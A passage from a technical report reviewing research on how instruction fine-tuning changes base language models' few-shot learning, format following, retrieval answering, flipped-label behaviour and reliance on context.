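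Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to updates meant to make the model more helpful, which they say can weaken habits such as waiting before a retry and copying without paraphrasing. The scores show that a newer version can be less reliable at a strict format, but the explanation is less certain because the researchers did not isolate any particular change in OpenAI's training. GPT-5.2's scores recovered, so further post-training does not inevitably cause such a drop.

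### Can a prompt do the same job?

If fine-tuning mainly teaches a model the form of an assistant's answer, a good prompt might teach a base model the same thing. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* with a prompt called URIAL. The prompt is about 1,000 tokens long. It describes how an assistant should behave and gives three fixed examples of questions with polite, well-organized answers. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the answers to 1,000 requests on a five-point scale. The base Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with URIAL, higher than the fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct at 4.44. The base Llama-2-7B averaged 2.90 with a simple template and 4.33 with URIAL, still below its fine-tuned chat version at 4.47.

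Lin and colleagues also examined which words fine-tuning changes. They had Llama-2-7b-chat write answers and checked how the base model ranked each token the chat model chose. The base model ranked the same token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. Most of the large differences involved style, such as "Thank", "However" and safety warnings. The researchers argue that the knowledge in an answer comes mainly from the base model. These averages are less reassuring for unusual formats, because the differences were greatest at the beginning of an answer and an answer such as "K7" is very short.

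A later paper, *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024), found that the prompt was a weaker substitute for fine-tuning than these scores suggest. It compared nine base models, prompted with URIAL, against their fine-tuned versions on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations graded out of 10. Averaged over both turns, the fine-tuned version scored higher in all nine pairs, although the base model with URIAL was ahead on the first turn in two. The gaps were much wider on the second turn. The GPT-4 base model with URIAL scored 7.96 on the first turn and 5.04 on the second, while the fine-tuned GPT-4 scored 8.96 and 9.03.

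The weak second turns may be partly due to the prompt, since URIAL's examples all end after one reply. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two turns, Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the fine-tuned model's 7.73. Adding more single-turn examples stopped helping after 10 to 30. With the same high-quality examples, prompting and fine-tuning did about equally well on the first turn, but fine-tuning was clearly better on the second.

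Some of URIAL's success came from how Lin and colleagues generated text. They always took the most probable next token and penalized repetition. With those settings, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first turns without any examples and 7.00 with URIAL. The base model's score depended heavily on the settings, especially on how much randomness they allowed, while the fine-tuned version did well with all of them. Fine-tuning therefore made the model more reliable across settings, which a single score under the best settings would not show.

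These grades all measure general quality, so unlike IFEval, they don't show whether a prompted base model would meet an exact word limit or print a code with nothing after it.

A base model also needs little training to begin following instructions. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on about 1,000 answers without their questions. Another language model rated its replies better than those of a model trained on both questions and answers in 43% of comparisons, where 50% would mean equal quality. Without fine-tuning, the base model won only 2.4% of such comparisons. Yet before fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B already gave the right answer to a request a higher probability than an answer to a different request in about 80% of cases. It could already match answers to requests, but it gave other kinds of text a higher probability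 than either answer.

Training on a single kind of task also worked. After Hewitt and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B only on poems, it wrote ordinary prose when asked for other things and won 22.9% of comparisons. Training only on school math problems gave 23.7%, and recipes gave 14.6%. But the model trained only on chess games answered almost every request with a list of moves and won 2.1%. With no fine-tuning, the model won 24.4% under three handwritten rules, which made it more likely to stop as its answer grew longer, discouraged repetition and changed the probabilities of 15 words. Fine-tuned versions of OLMo-7B, whose developers had not intentionally included instruction data in base training, gave broadly similar results.

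These win rates are far above those of the base models, but most fall well short of full instruction tuning. The models trained on narrow tasks only sometimes carried the training format over to other tasks. The poetry model did not turn every answer into a poem, but the math-trained model often ended answers to unrelated questions with four hash marks and a number, as its training examples did.

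## Does fine-tuning weaken learning from examples in the prompt?

A few-shot prompt suits a base model, which only has to continue the series of solved examples. Fine-tuning trains models mostly on instructions, and InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on some few-shot tests. In newer comparisons, however, base and fine-tuned versions score about equally well on average on ordinary tasks with examples in the prompt. Base models had their largest leads in tests whose conditions favored them.

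### Blending the two versions

İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving INSTRUCT Models for Free*, compared 18 open-weight base models with their fine-tuned versions and also tested mixtures of the two. They used partial adaptation, which computes a new model from the two sets of weights:

new weights = base weights + λ × (fine-tuned weights − base weights)

At λ = 0 the result is the base model, and at λ = 1 it is the fine-tuned model. If a weight is 0.20 in the base model and 0.28 in the fine-tuned model, it becomes 0.22 at λ = 0.25. The method needs no training. Developers rarely release intermediate fine-tuning checkpoints, so the researchers used this method as a stand-in for them. They tried nine values of λ, in steps of one eighth.

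They tested every mixture on 21 tasks, including general knowledge, common sense, sentiment, reading comprehension and arithmetic on financial tables. Twelve tasks had one solved example in the prompt, and the other nine had two to 20. The table gives average scores out of 100. The last column shows how much the best mixture's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 differed from the fine-tuned model's, in percentage points.

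| Model | Base | Fine-tuned | Best | λ of best | AlpacaEval 2 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 51.9 | 50.5 | 52.8 | 5/8 | −4.4 |
| Llama-2 70B | 64.8 | 60.9 | 65.9 | 2/8 | −16.6 |
| Llama-3 8B | 59.4 | 58.3 | 61.9 | 4/8 | −15.8 |
| Llama-3 70B | 68.5 | 66.6 | 70.4 | 3/8 | −6.0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 59.3 | 61.2 | 62.4 | 5/8 | −5.6 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 69.0 | 69.8 | 71.3 | 4/8 | −5.3 |
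| Llama-3.2 1B | 43.2 | 45.4 | 45.9 | 5/8 | −8.9 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 53.6 | 55.6 | 57.2 | 5/8 | −8.9 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 69.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 5/8 | −0.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 56.6 | 53.3 | 58.6 | 2/8 | −6.7 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 57.1 | 58.9 | 59.5 | 6/8 | −1.6 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 62.5 | 63.1 | 64.1 | 5/8 | −5.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 62.2 | 61.4 | 63.2 | 3/8 | −14.5 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 67.4 | 65.1 | 67.4 | 0 | not tested |
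| Gemma-2 9B | 57.6 | 58.2 | 59.6 | 4/8 | −6.5 |
| OLMo 7B | 51.1 | 49.1 | 52.7 | 5/8 | −6.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 55.7 | 55.4 | 57.9 | 4/8 | −7.4 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 60.2 | 61.1 | 61.5 | 6/8 | −4.0 |

The base version scored higher in nine pairs and the fine-tuned version in the other nine. The base models averaged 59.4 across all 18 pairs, and the fine-tuned models averaged 59.1.

In newer releases, the fine-tuned version more often outperforms the base model. Among the 70-billion-parameter Llama models, fine-tuning lowered few-shot scores by 3.9 points in Llama 2 and 1.9 in Llama 3, but raised them by 0.8 in Llama 3.1 and 1.0 in Llama 3.3. In Mistral 7B, it lowered scores by 3.3 points in version 0.1 but raised them by 1.8 in version 0.3. Whether fine-tuning weakens few-shot performance therefore seems to depend on how developers do it, and later methods have often avoided the loss.

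All 18 models did best at a λ below 1. For Mixtral 8x22B, the best setting was the base model itself. For the other 17, a mixture beat both the base and fine-tuned versions, by as much as 2.5 points for Llama-3 8B. In those 17 models, moving partway from the base model toward the fine-tuned one improved few-shot performance, but moving the rest of the way reversed some of that improvement.

These gains are probably slightly overstated. İrsoy and colleagues chose the best of nine settings on the same items they used for the final score, and the best setting can't score below either end of the range. Luck probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, though, because 13 of the 18 best settings lie between 3/8 and 5/8.

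The best setting also depended on the task. All seven models from Llama 3 to Llama 3.3 did best at λ = 1/8 or 2/8 on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely ending to a passage, which is close to what base models do in training. On a task that involves finding the names in a financial text, with 20 examples in the prompt, the same models did best at 4/8 or above, two of them at λ = 1. This result fits poorly with the idea that fine-tuning mainly damages learning from examples, because this task has the most examples and one of the stricter output formats.

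Fine-tuning has similarly mixed effects on models that write code. In *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026), most fine-tuned models were worse than their base versions at filling a gap in the middle of existing code, but they were generally better at completing code when given a written description of its purpose. The losses on gap-filling were much larger for DeepSeek-Coder than for Qwen2.5-Coder, so how the developer trains the model seems to matter here too.

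### What the scores leave out

The 21 tasks are a weak test of whether models keep to a format. On eight of them, İrsoy and colleagues only compared the probabilities of the allowed options, so format failures could not show up. On two more, they also had the model write answers, and kept the result from whichever method scored better.

The other 11 tasks did require written answers, and most of them used F1, a score that combines the share of the model's words that appear in the correct answer with the share of the correct answer's words that the model wrote. If the correct answer is "Ottawa" and the model writes "The capital of Canada is Ottawa", the F1 score is about 0.33 instead of 1. Correct but wordy answers therefore lose points much as partly wrong ones do, and the averages do not separate the two.

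The prompts were plain text without chat markers. The fine-tuned models might have scored higher with their chat templates, or lower if the templates had made their answers wordier.

The tasks were also familiar, and their labels kept their ordinary meanings. The study did not test arbitrary labels such as K7 and Q2, or labels with swapped meanings, so it is only indirect evidence about the most unusual formats.

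### The price of turning fine-tuning down

The mixtures that did best with few-shot prompts were worse assistants than the fully fine-tuned models. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4o compared their answers with those of an earlier version of GPT-4, their win rates were 0.9 to 16.6 points lower, with a median drop of 6.5 points. The largest drop was for Llama-2 70B, whose best mixture scored 5 points higher than the fine-tuned version on the few-shot tasks but 16.6 points lower on AlpacaEval 2.

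A milder mixture can lower the win rate much less, especially in large models. İrsoy and colleagues looked for settings that reduced the win rate by no more than 1% of its value. At λ = 0.625, the mixture's few-shot score was higher than the fine-tuned model's by 5.9% for Llama-2 70B and 4.9% for Llama-3 70B. At λ = 0.75, it was 1.7% higher for Llama-3.3 70B. The Llama-2 70B mixture scores about 64.5 points, slightly below the base model's 64.8, so it recovers most of what the model lost in fine-tuning. The mixtures for the two newer models score higher than their base versions.

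The researchers suggest that some developers may already do something similar to partial adaptation. Llama 3.3's developers averaged several checkpoints during training, and partial adaptation improved that model much less than it improved Llama 2 70B.

### Answering from retrieved documents

Companies often use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds relevant documents and adds them to a language model's prompt. Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024) reported in *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy* that base models did 20% better at this on average than fine-tuned models. They tested four pairs of base and fine-tuned models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on two sets of factual questions, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The prompt told the model to extract the answer from the documents and to reply "NO-RES" if none contained it.

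The chat template accounted for some of the largest gaps. With one document, Llama 2 7B answered 23.9% of Natural Questions correctly. Its chat version answered 16.1% without the template and 3.4% with it. The prompt asked for a short answer, but the chat version tended to write a full sentence with the template. The researchers cut off every response on this question set after 15 tokens, and an opening such as "Based on the provided documents, the answer is" uses most of them.

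A second prompt raised the limit to 200 tokens, included one solved example and asked the model to quote its evidence. With ten documents, the chat version without its template scored 32.1%, close to the base model's 35.8%. The gap had been more than 10 points under the first prompt. Because several things changed at once, the example may not be what narrowed it. With the template, the chat version still scored only 12.9%, so the short limit did not fully explain its low score. Base models scored higher than fine-tuned ones in every comparison under the second prompt.

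Base models also gained accuracy by ignoring an instruction to reply "NO-RES" when the documents did not contain the answer. In these cases, the base Llama 2 7B seldom replied "NO-RES" and often gave the right answer from memory, which counted as correct. The chat version replied "NO-RES" more often, though still only 30% of the time with one document. When Cuconasu and colleagues removed the instruction, the fine-tuned models' accuracy rose slightly but the base models stayed ahead, so the instruction explains only a small part of the difference.

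Cuconasu and colleagues had limited computing resources, so they stored the models' weights at reduced precision and tested none above 8 billion parameters. They repeated the 20% figure when they published the paper at a workshop in 2026. İrsoy and colleagues' results partly support the finding in larger models. They tested models on the same two question sets, with retrieved Wikipedia passages and one solved example in the prompt. On TriviaQA, all seven models from Llama 3 to Llama 3.3 did best at a λ of 3/8 or less, near the base end. On Natural Questions, the best λ ranged from 1/8 to 7/8.

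### Mathematics and medical calculation

The largest drop after fine-tuning appears in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026), which compares eight pairs of base and fine-tuned models with between 0.6 billion and a trillion parameters. On GSM8K's school math problems, with no solved examples in the prompt, the base Llama3-70B scored 90.82% and its fine-tuned version 58.15%, a difference of 32.67 points. With eight examples, the scores were 95.37% and 91.51%, so the difference shrank to 3.86 points. Across all eight pairs, the base and fine-tuned versions won four times each when the prompt included examples.

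All of these scores are pass@20, which counts a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts is right. This measure favors models with varied answers (see the second section), and the sampling procedure made the base models' answers much more varied than the fine-tuned models'. Each base model started from 20 different first tokens and then continued with the most probable text. The fine-tuned models produced 20 samples at a temperature of 0.05, which raises each token's probability to the power of 20 before rescaling. If one token has a probability of 60% and the only alternative has 40%, the model picks the alternative about once in 3,300 times. The fine-tuned models' 20 attempts were therefore often nearly identical.

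This difference could account for a large part of the base models' scores. A model with only an 11% chance of solving each problem would reach 90% over 20 independent attempts. The base models' attempts were not independent, and their success rate per attempt was probably higher, but we can't tell from pass@20 how much higher. Munjal and colleagues left testing both versions with identical sampling to future work.

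Llama3-70B and the other large fine-tuned models scored above 90% on pass@20 when given eight examples, so pass@20 does not explain the fine-tuned models' low scores without examples. The required answer format is a more likely cause. The fine-tuned models had to put their reasoning and answer into JSON, while the base models wrote freely and a small language model extracted their answers. The fine-tuned Kimi-K2, which has a trillion parameters, scored 67.63%, while the fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B scored 84.84%. Kimi-K2 is unlikely to be worse at school math than a model less than a thousandth of its size, so its low score probably comes from trouble with the format or with how its answers were read.

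On MedCalc, a set of medical calculations based on patient notes, the base version outscored the fine-tuned version in six of eight pairs without a solved example in the prompt and in seven of eight with one. The base Llama3-70B's score rose from 51.67% to 61.60% with the example, while the fine-tuned version's fell from 44.89% to 42.50%. At first sight, this is the study's best evidence that fine-tuning weakens learning from examples.

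However, the results by category suggest that varied guessing helped the base models here too. Without an example, the base Qwen3-0.6B solved 93.33% of the diagnosis problems, while the fine-tuned Kimi-K2 solved 68.33%. Medical scores for diagnosis are often small whole numbers, so 20 different guesses have a good chance of including the right one. The same small model solved 5% of the date calculations, which are much harder to guess.

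Some of the MedCalc figures also look like copying errors. Without examples, the base versions of SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B have identical scores in six of seven categories. The base Qwen3-0.6B's scores with one example match the base Qwen3-8B's scores without any, to the second decimal place in every category. We would need a rerun with one attempt per problem, or with equally varied attempts, to establish whether the fine-tuned models really learned less from the example.

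The results also depended on the grading program. On Math-500, a harder set of math problems, the base Qwen3-14B beat its fine-tuned version by 10.8 points under one grader and by 0.8 under another. Both graders had trouble with correct answers in unexpected notation. Fine-tuning helped the smallest models most on this test. Llama3-3B's score rose from 29.0% to 67.2% under the first grader and from 33.6% to 64.2% under the second.

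### Evidence that fine-tuning changes little

Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, tested whether models know how common things are in the US population. For example, they asked whether a person of a certain age, sex and education level had ever used marijuana, and compared the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" with survey data. A score of 100 means the model's distribution is statistically indistinguishable from the true one, and zero means it is no better than a simple baseline, such as giving every answer the same probability.

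The researchers compared five pairs of base and fine-tuned models, including Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, on 94 such tasks. In every family, the fine-tuned version did at least as well overall as the base version. Fine-tuning raised the score from zero on a number of tasks and lowered it on a few, mainly in the DeepSeek and Gemma 3 families.

This counts against the idea that fine-tuning generally destroys what a base model knows about varied populations. But all the scores were low, and Plečko and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning made no substantial difference. The prompts also contained no solved examples, unlike those in many few-shot tests of steerability. The researchers read the probabilities of the answer letters instead of having the models write answers. The benchmark therefore tests knowledge from training, not the ability to learn a distribution or a format from the prompt.

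In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2 7B, Llama-2 13B and Mistral 7B on 20,000 examples from 37 tasks, without preference training. They compared each fine-tuned model without examples in the prompt to its base version with examples. Across a varied set of tasks, the two versions' scores were significantly correlated, so tasks that were hard for one were usually hard for the other. The researchers argue that fine-tuning extends what a base model can already do with examples and doesn't create fundamentally new abilities.

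A correlation is weak evidence about which version is better, because it would be perfect even if fine-tuning lowered every score by 10 points. On SNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, the fine-tuned Llama-2 13B scored 80.7% and the base model 37.0%, but SNLI was part of the fine-tuning data. On six reasoning tasks unlike anything in that data, the base model with examples in its prompt scored 0.8 to 7.2 points higher than the fine-tuned model, so the examples helped slightly more than fine-tuning on other tasks did. Bigoulaeva and colleagues did not give the fine-tuned models the same examples, so their results don't show whether those models had become worse at using them.

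A further experiment made the format less familiar by replacing the headings "Premise" and "Hypothesis" with "Input 1" and "Input 2" in tasks about whether one sentence follows from another. This is a milder change than using K7 and Q2 as answers, because the headings only name parts of the question. Even so, both the base and fine-tuned versions of Llama-2 13B tended to score lower with the neutral headings. The experiment covered only one training run, but it suggests that some of the difficulty with unfamiliar formats exists before fine-tuning.

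## Do fine-tuned models follow prompts that contradict what they have learned?

The tasks in the previous section kept their labels' ordinary meanings. A prompt can also contradict what a model learned in training, either by giving familiar words a new meaning or by stating something false. In most comparisons, fine-tuned models follow short contradictions less often than their base versions. The gap nearly disappears when a false claim appears in a detailed passage. Following the prompt less often is clearly a loss when the prompt sets a convention, such as what a label means, but it can be an advantage when the prompt is wrong.

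### Flipped labels and meaningless labels

Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, designed two tests to separate what a model learns from the examples in a prompt from what it already knows about the labels. In the flipped-label test, the examples reverse the labels' usual meanings. For film reviews, a short version of the prompt might look like this:

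```
Input: A warm and funny film.
Output: Negative

Input: Two hours I will never get back.
Output: Positive

Input: The best thing I have seen all year.
Output:
```

A model that follows the examples answers "Negative". The researchers scored answers against the ordinary labels, so this answer counted as wrong, and accuracy below 50% meant the model was following the prompt. A model that is right 80% of the time with ordinary labels would score 20% if it reversed every answer.

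The meaningless-label test replaces the labels with words that have nothing to do with the task:

```
Input: A warm and funny film.
Output: Foo

Input: Two hours I will never get back.
Output: Bar

Input: The best thing I have seen all year.
Output:
```

The right answer is "Foo". High accuracy means that the model learned the labels from the examples. This is the same problem as sorting messages into K7 and Q2.

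The real prompts contained 16 examples of each label. The tasks included judging sentiment, detecting hate speech and recognizing duplicate questions, with 100 test items each. The researchers measured the effect of fine-tuning by comparing three sizes of Google's PaLM, a base model, with Flan-PaLM, a version of it fine-tuned on a large collection of tasks written as instructions.

When all the labels in the examples were reversed, PaLM's accuracy fell to as low as 31%, so it often followed the reversed labels. Flan-PaLM's accuracy did not fall below chance at any size. With meaningless labels, however, the fine-tuned models did better than the base models. Flan-PaLM-8B beat PaLM-8B by 9.6% and nearly matched PaLM-62B.

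These results are compatible because fine-tuning can strengthen two influences at once. Suppose the examples add E to the log-odds of the label they support, and the labels' ordinary meanings add M to the log-odds of the label that fits the input. The log-odds of the label that the examples support are then E + M with ordinary labels, E with meaningless labels, and E − M with flipped labels, because flipping makes the two influences oppose each other. The invented numbers below show how a model can improve on one test and get worse on the other.

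| | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of the examples (E) | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Influence of the label's meaning (M) | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Ordinary labels: probability of the right label | 82% | 97% |
| Meaningless labels: probability of the right label | 73% | 82% |
| Flipped labels: probability of following the examples | 62% | 38% |

Flan-PaLM's training makes this pattern plausible. Some of its training prompts contained solved examples, so the model practiced learning from them. But the labels in those prompts had their ordinary meanings, so the model never had to choose between the examples and the meaning of a word. Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues likewise conclude that fine-tuning made both the examples and the meanings of the labels more influential, but had a larger effect on the influence of meaning.

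PaLM and Flan-PaLM are only one family, and a fine-tuned model from outside it did follow flipped labels. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which had also gone through instruction training, fell from 90.3% accuracy with ordinary labels to 22.5% with flipped ones. The base GPT-3 models never fell clearly below chance. The researchers did not treat this as a comparison of base and fine-tuned versions, because they could not establish that the OpenAI models differed only in fine-tuning. The result still shows that a model can reverse its labels to match the examples after instruction training.

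### Restoring the ability with symbol tuning

If fine-tuning on ordinary labels teaches a model to rely on their meaning, fine-tuning on arbitrary labels might correct this. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) tested the idea in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*. They fine-tuned Flan-PaLM on 22 classification datasets after removing the instructions and replacing the labels with random numbers, strings of letters or unrelated words. The model could work out the task only from the examples in each training prompt, which contained 2 to 10 per label.

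They then tested the models on 11 other tasks, using symbols that had not appeared in training. For the flipped-label test, they also reversed the labels of the test items, so a higher score means the model followed the examples more often. Flan-PaLM scored far below chance before symbol tuning, which raised its score by 26.5 points at 8 billion parameters, 33.7 at 62 billion and 34.0 at 540 billion, although the training data contained no flipped labels.

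The symbol-tuned models followed flipped labels about as well as the original PaLM models, or better. They scored well above chance on a few tasks, but their average scores were not significantly better than guessing.

The effect on other prompts depended on model size. The table shows accuracy before and after symbol tuning. Guessing would give 42.4%.

| Model | Ordinary labels, with instruction | Meaningless labels, with instruction | Meaningless labels, no instruction |
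|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM-8B | 63.9 → 57.6 | 42.4 → 58.2 | 44.2 → 52.8 |
| Flan-PaLM-62B | 74.3 → 75.5 | 57.0 → 71.4 | 50.5 → 60.3 |
| Flan-PaLM-540B | 82.2 → 84.4 | 70.7 → 80.0 | 58.1 → 63.6 |

Before symbol tuning, Flan-PaLM-8B performed at or near chance with meaningless labels, so it was not reliable at them despite outperforming PaLM-8B in the earlier study. The prompts in this test had only four examples per label, compared with 16 in the earlier study, and the tasks were different.

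Symbol tuning made the two larger models better in every setting, but the 8-billion-parameter model lost 6.3 points on ordinary labels with an instruction and 7.3 points without one. Wei, Hou and colleagues suggest that the small model overfitted and lost some of its prior knowledge. A company that uses only its own codes might accept that loss, but a general assistant needs the ordinary meanings too. Symbol tuning needs only 1,000 to 2,000 steps to produce the benefit, and 1,000 steps took 16 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model.

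*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports a similar pattern on a task that asks whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. When "yes" and "no" swapped meanings, models given examples in the prompt without fine-tuning performed very poorly. Fine-tuning worked much better, especially when the training prompts also contained examples.

### Do smaller open models ever override a label?

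*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) reported that eight open-weight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters never overrode the meaning of a label on any of eight tasks.

However, the override rate would be zero for any model, even one that followed the flipped examples perfectly. An answer counted as an override only if it matched both the true label and the flipped label. If a review is positive, its flipped label is negative, so no answer can match both.

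The accuracy figures in the paper's appendix are more informative. Six of the eight models were fine-tuned assistants from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, and one was the base Llama-3.1-8B. The last is listed as Qwen2.5-7B, the name of a base model, but the paper does not say which version it was, so only Llama-3.1-8B allows a clear comparison of base and fine-tuned versions. The table gives its accuracy against the ordinary labels with eight examples in the prompt, so a lower score in the flipped columns means the model followed the examples more.

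| Task | Base, ordinary | Base, flipped | Fine-tuned, ordinary | Fine-tuned, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (SST-2) | 91.9 | 37.4 | 92.5 | 47.4 |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 92.2 | 41.1 | 93.7 | 48.4 |
| Hate speech (ETHOS) | 75.2 | 34.6 | 66.8 | 53.7 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 71.1 | 54.4 | 64.6 | 44.7 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 77.3 | 60.1 | 78.4 | 71.6 |
| News topics (AG News) | 87.9 | 38.0 | 85.6 | 43.9 |
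| Logical inference (SNLI) | 70.4 | 54.8 | 74.8 | 53.9 |
| Logical inference (MNLI) | 71.3 | 57.4 | 77.6 | 58.9 |

With ordinary labels, the base model averages 79.7% accuracy and the fine-tuned model 79.3%. With flipped labels, the base model averages 47.2% and the fine-tuned model 52.8%, and the base model's accuracy fell lower on six of the eight tasks. On short film reviews, which have only two labels, the base model's 37.4% accuracy means that it gave the flipped label 62.6% of the time. The prompt therefore partly overrode what the model had learned, even though the model has only 8 billion parameters.

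Fine-tuned models also sometimes followed flipped labels. Scored against the labels' ordinary meanings, Mistral-7B-Instruct fell to 37.0% on long film reviews. Gemma-3-4B stayed above 81% on both sets of reviews, so it mostly kept to the ordinary meanings.

Two features of the prompts made it harder for the examples to override what the models had learned. The prompts contained at most eight examples in total, whereas the tests comparing PaLM with Flan-PaLM used 16 per label. The base Llama's score on short reviews fell from 66.4% with four flipped examples to 37.4% with eight, so further examples might have had more effect. Each prompt also opened with an instruction to classify the text using the ordinary labels, so a fine-tuned model that kept to their ordinary meanings was arguably following the instruction, even though it disregarded the examples.

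Even smaller models respond to examples with swapped labels. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) gave seven models with about a billion parameters, mostly base models, up to 32 examples whose labels were consistently swapped. They also swapped the labels of the test items, and every model scored higher with the examples than without. But a model without examples gives the ordinary labels, which count as wrong here, so it scores badly. The gain therefore shows that the examples changed the models' answers, but not that the models did better than guessing.

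### How reliance on the context rises and falls during training

A prompt can contradict a fact the model has learned, as well as the meaning of a label. Context reliance is the model's tendency to answer from the prompt when the two conflict. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, an ICLR paper, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025) found that context reliance rises at first during fine-tuning, but then falls as training continues. The fall may be surprising, because many requests come with a document, a table or other material that the model has to use.

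They fine-tuned three base models, Llama-2 7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B, on general instruction datasets and measured context reliance every 50 training steps. All of this training was SFT. They built their main measurements on three sets of conflicts:

- The biographies describe 500 real people but swap details such as names. One passage gives Leonardo da Vinci's life story to Enrico Fermi and asks who made the *Mona Lisa*. The answer from the context is Fermi.
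- The world facts consist of 400 questions about invented events. In one passage, an earthquake in 2030 destroys much of Kabul and the Afghan government moves the capital to Herat. The answers appear at different points in the passages, so a model cannot succeed by copying from the beginning.
- The quotations ask for a famous saying with a changed ending. One prompt requests a quote that ends in "heavy" and then supplies "Absence makes the heart grow". A model that follows the request writes "heavy", while one that answers from memory writes "fonder".

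The quotations most resemble the unusual formats in this report because they make no false claim about the world and contain an explicit rule that conflicts with a strong habit.

As Llama-2 7B trained on TULU, one of the instruction datasets, its context reliance rose from about 30% to 60% and then fell to around 35%. It rose from 40% to almost 90% on the world facts and from 40% to 70% on the quotations before falling on both. The same rise and fall appeared across the three model families and three instruction datasets. The peak often came well before the model had seen all the training data once.

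The average score on four standard tests of math, general knowledge, science reasoning and reading comprehension kept rising long after context reliance had peaked. A developer who chose a checkpoint by those scores alone would miss the decline.

After this drop from its peak, the fine-tuned Llama-2 was at about 35%, still slightly above its starting point of 30%, so the result does not show that fine-tuning made it worse than the base model. The starting point may also understate what the base model could do, because Goyal and colleagues put every question into the fine-tuning dataset's instruction template, which was unfamiliar to the base model. Part of the early rise may come from learning that template.

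### Why more training can reduce context reliance

Goyal and colleagues begin their explanation by distinguishing training examples that require information in the prompt from those the model can answer from memory. The model needs the table of scores to rank five players, but it can say which country Lionel Messi plays for without using the account of his career in the prompt.

In some training examples, the model needs the context to start the answer but can finish it from memory. Suppose a request asks for the top scorers from a country named in the context. During training, the model predicts each part of the answer from the correct text before it. Once that text includes the first player's name, the model can often infer the country and no longer needs the context.

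SFT minimizes −log p, where p is the probability of the correct next token. The training signal on that token's score is 1 − p, so the tokens the model predicts worst have the largest effect. The numbers below are only illustrative.

| Stage of training | Examples that need the context | Examples answerable from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Early | p = 0.05, signal 0.95 | p = 0.60, signal 0.40 |
| Late | p = 0.98, signal 0.02 | p = 0.80, signal 0.20 |

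Early in training, the examples that can be answered only from the context have the most effect, and the model learns to use the context. Once the model predicts those answers well, they affect training less, and the examples it can also answer from memory have the larger effect. In these examples, the context and the model's memory point to the same answer, but memory often supports it more strongly, so the model can improve further by giving memory more weight. This does no harm while the two agree, but it favors the remembered answer when a later prompt contradicts it.

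Goyal and colleagues proved that this reversal can happen in a network with one layer and one attention head. The first training step moves attention toward the context, and the second moves it back toward the subject of the question. The proof depends on several simplifying assumptions and a suitable learning rate, so it does not establish what happens in a model with billions of parameters.

Their experiments on Llama-2 7B are stronger evidence. They first tested whether the model was memorizing more facts that contradicted the test passages. About 5% of Alpaca, one of the instruction datasets, mentioned countries or capitals, but removing those examples did not prevent the decline on questions about capitals. Keeping only the roughly 30% of Alpaca examples that came with a context did not help either. Performance rose and then fell even when they trained the model on SQuAD, a reading test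 in which the passage always contains the answer word for word.

The researchers then removed the 25% of examples whose answers the model could predict best without the context. With those examples gone, context reliance barely fell on Alpaca and did not fall on SQuAD. This supports their explanation that the decline comes largely from examples the model can answer from memory.

### Remedies and their costs

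Filtering the data is the most direct remedy, but it requires a dataset that separates the context from the question, which many instruction datasets don't do. It also discards useful training material. The model trained on filtered Alpaca scored lower on the standard tests than the model trained on the full dataset.

Another remedy is to add training examples in which the context contradicts a known fact, so that answering from memory gives the wrong answer. When Goyal and colleagues added such examples to Alpaca, equal to 10% of its size, the model did much better on the biographies, which resemble the added data. It did not improve on the quotations, and its accuracy on SQuAD fell from 76% to 62%. With TULU, they added only 1%, which did not significantly change SQuAD accuracy but also helped little.

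They also tried updating only the query and key weights, which determine where a model attends, and not the weights that store more of its factual knowledge. This increased reliance on context for the world facts but not for the biographies or quotations, and it could lower scores on the standard tests. Telling the model to answer only from the context did not prevent the decline in context reliance.

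Symbol tuning and the added contradictions both work by making the model's existing associations useless for the training task. Both helped most on prompts similar to their training data, and both could reduce performance where those associations were correct. Symbol tuning generalized better: it taught models to handle flipped labels they had never seen in training, while Goyal and colleagues' added facts did not teach the model to change the ending of a quotation.

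### A short false claim and a detailed one

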